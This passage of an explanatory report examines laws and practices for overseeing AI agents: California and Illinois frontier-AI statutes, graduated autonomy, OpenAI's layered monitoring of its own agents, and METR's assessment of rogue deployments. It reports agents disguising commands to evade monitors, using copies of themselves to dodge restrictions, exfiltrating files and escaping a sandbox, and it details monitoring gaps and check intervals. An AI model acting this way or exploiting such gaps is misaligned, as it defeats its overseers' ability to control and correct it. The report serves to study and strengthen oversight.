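Another California law covers companies that develop the most advanced models, including their internal use of those models. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around "oversight mechanisms" (the law's wording, quoted in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*). These larger developers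 must also send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition covers a loss of control that injures somebody, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert safety controls. A break-in that hurt nobody, like the one at the Medicare portal, may not qualify. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline doesn't limit how long discovery takes, and companies have taken weeks or months to notice what their agents did.

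Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026 that goes further on outside checks. From 2028, large developers must pay for an independent audit every year and publish a redacted version, as National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports. Like California's law on advanced models, it is aimed at developers, not the companies that use their products. None of these laws stops an ordinary business from turning on auto-approve and leaving an agent unsupervised, unless the agent does one of the few jobs that the law singles out.

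### Proposals to ban autonomy or make agents earn it

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argued in 2025 for a much simpler rule, that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argued that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and were most concerned about risks to human life. They did not object to agents that leave people with some control.

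A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would spare organisations from judging whether such an agent is reliable enough. But autonomy alone is a poor measure of danger, which also depends heavily on what the agent can access. Users can also make a permitted agent close to a banned one by changing its settings, so the ban would have to cover use as well as development.

OpenAI took a more permissive approach in the practices for governing agents that it published in December 2023, before most companies had agents. It suggested testing whether an agent suits the task, requiring approval for consequential actions, using another AI model to monitor the agent, and ensuring that people can always shut it down. Vendors now offer versions of most of these measures, but OpenAI left open how much approval or monitoring is enough.

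Many experts now favour graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An international group that met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted this idea in its non-binding principles for managing agents. Its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included AI company staff, academics and government researchers. The group held that people cannot approve every action in a long task, so organisations should decide in advance where a person must step in, based on how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. They can combine approvals with live monitoring, batch reviews and help from AI.

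Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, is one example of such a mixture. It asked users to confirm actions with real consequences and refused some high-risk tasks. On sensitive websites, such as email, it worked only while the user was actively watching.

Graduated autonomy resembles California's staged testing of driverless cars. It is hard to decide when an office agent should get more freedom. After 300 supervised runs without a serious failure, an organisation could be 95% confident only that the rate of such failures is below about 1%. That assumes the supervisor noticed every failure, which is hard to believe given the experiments on human supervisors. These results also become less relevant when the vendor replaces the model or the owner gives the agent new permissions.

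Vendors may grant autonomy before a customer has any record to judge by. Anthropic relied on its own tests of the classifier when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions. A customer's first session could then run without anyone approving each action.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

AI companies have more reason than most to watch their agents closely, since they use their most capable models before anyone else does. In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to review everything an agent had seen and done, including its reasoning, across 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The model reviewed most sessions after they had ended, and OpenAI sent the more serious cases it flagged to people within 30 minutes.

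The monitor detected agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling on other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process had sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent began sending back instructions to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion and reported finding no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

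Readers objected that a scheming model might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system accepted the concern, but replied that several monitors, including older models, checked each session, and that the usual problem was a model too focused on completing its task. Another reader questioned OpenAI's evidence that the monitor worked. The monitor had flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, and more, but this is an easy test because employees tend to report the most obvious failures.

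The most important weakness was coverage. The 99.9% figure covered only coding traffic, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not run such monitors on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In August it extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and receives scores) that gave tools to models above a certain level of ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new rules. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the work if they cannot.

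Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, and that default may matter more than the speed of the alert. In June, OpenAI staff who saw warning signs let the evaluation continue.

Monitoring is also cheaper than human supervision. OpenAI estimates that it adds 20% to the computing cost of the monitored models. If prices rose in proportion, monitoring the 16 agents that built Carlini's compiler would have cost about $12 an hour, while the earlier assumption for one person was $75 an hour.

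NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the system had four stages by October. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the flagged activity, and an investigating agent reconstructs what happened in cases that still look suspicious. For sensitive work, an automated check then compares the agent's record with other data, such as network logs, before deciding whether to alert a person. For the most advanced training runs and the staff's coding agents, the system skips the classifiers and starts with the AI reviewer.

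For these runs and coding agents, the reviewer checks the record at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. A turn can last for hours, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. These more frequent checks would catch a slow escape from a sandbox, but a destructive command could take effect long before the next check. Preventing that requires permissions or a classifier that can block an action.

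OpenAI reports one good example of the new monitoring working. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The monitors detected the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. This is better evidence that the monitoring works than the replay of the July attack, because OpenAI did not already know what the monitors should find. It is still a single case, and OpenAI's account would not include escapes that the monitors missed.

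OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Outside testers who examined the monitoring system as it stood in July found gaps in its coverage, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

### What METR found inside four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined oversight at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared information, much of it non-public, about how they used and monitored AI internally.

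METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It examined what harmful actions the agents could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

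A rogue deployment is an unattended run that no organisation chose to start, so a company could have a strict policy against unattended agents and still have some running. This possibility weakens the old objection that no sensible organisation would leave a dangerous AI unsupervised, though it does not mean that METR found a rogue deployment.

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But before approving the release of its private information, any company could have withdrawn without the public being told, so a fifth company could in principle have taken part and left. The companies could also remove or anonymise private details, and METR noted this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

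METR discloses how its need for good relations with the companies affected its work. It set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, but readers cannot tell from the report which of the four companies had the weakest oversight.

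The reassuring part of METR's finding depends on what the agents could not yet do, so it will become less reassuring as models improve unless the companies' safeguards improve too. METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 and wants the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of this kind.

### What reaches a person

At OpenAI and Anthropic, software has largely replaced people in monitoring agents. People still make some important decisions, such as whether to pause a training run, but mostly about cases the software has selected. In Claude Code's auto mode, the software also decides whether to block an action, and the user may never look at the action.

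It is unclear whether such an arrangement would satisfy Article 14 if a company used it for a high-risk system. The company could argue that alerts let a person oversee a fast machine. A regulator could answer that someone who sees only flagged activity cannot detect problems the monitor misses. California's test for dismissals, which requires that the reviewer be able to verify the output independently, would be harder to pass. An engineer who receives an alert would need the time and skill to check the agent's record herself instead of trusting the monitor's summary.

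To catch some of the cases its classifiers miss, OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the classifiers always missed a certain kind of misbehaviour, each instance would have a one in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. It would have to happen about 59 times before the reviewer was 95% likely to have received at least one instance (1 − 0.95^59). If the AI reviewer also missed that kind of misbehaviour, no person would hear about any of the instances.

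People could read a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this would mostly reveal common problems. Suppose staff read 50 such sessions a week and recognise any misbehaviour they see. If it occurs in 1% of unflagged sessions, they have an 87% chance of finding an example within four weeks (1 − 0.99^200). If it occurs in one session in 10,000, the chance is about 2%.
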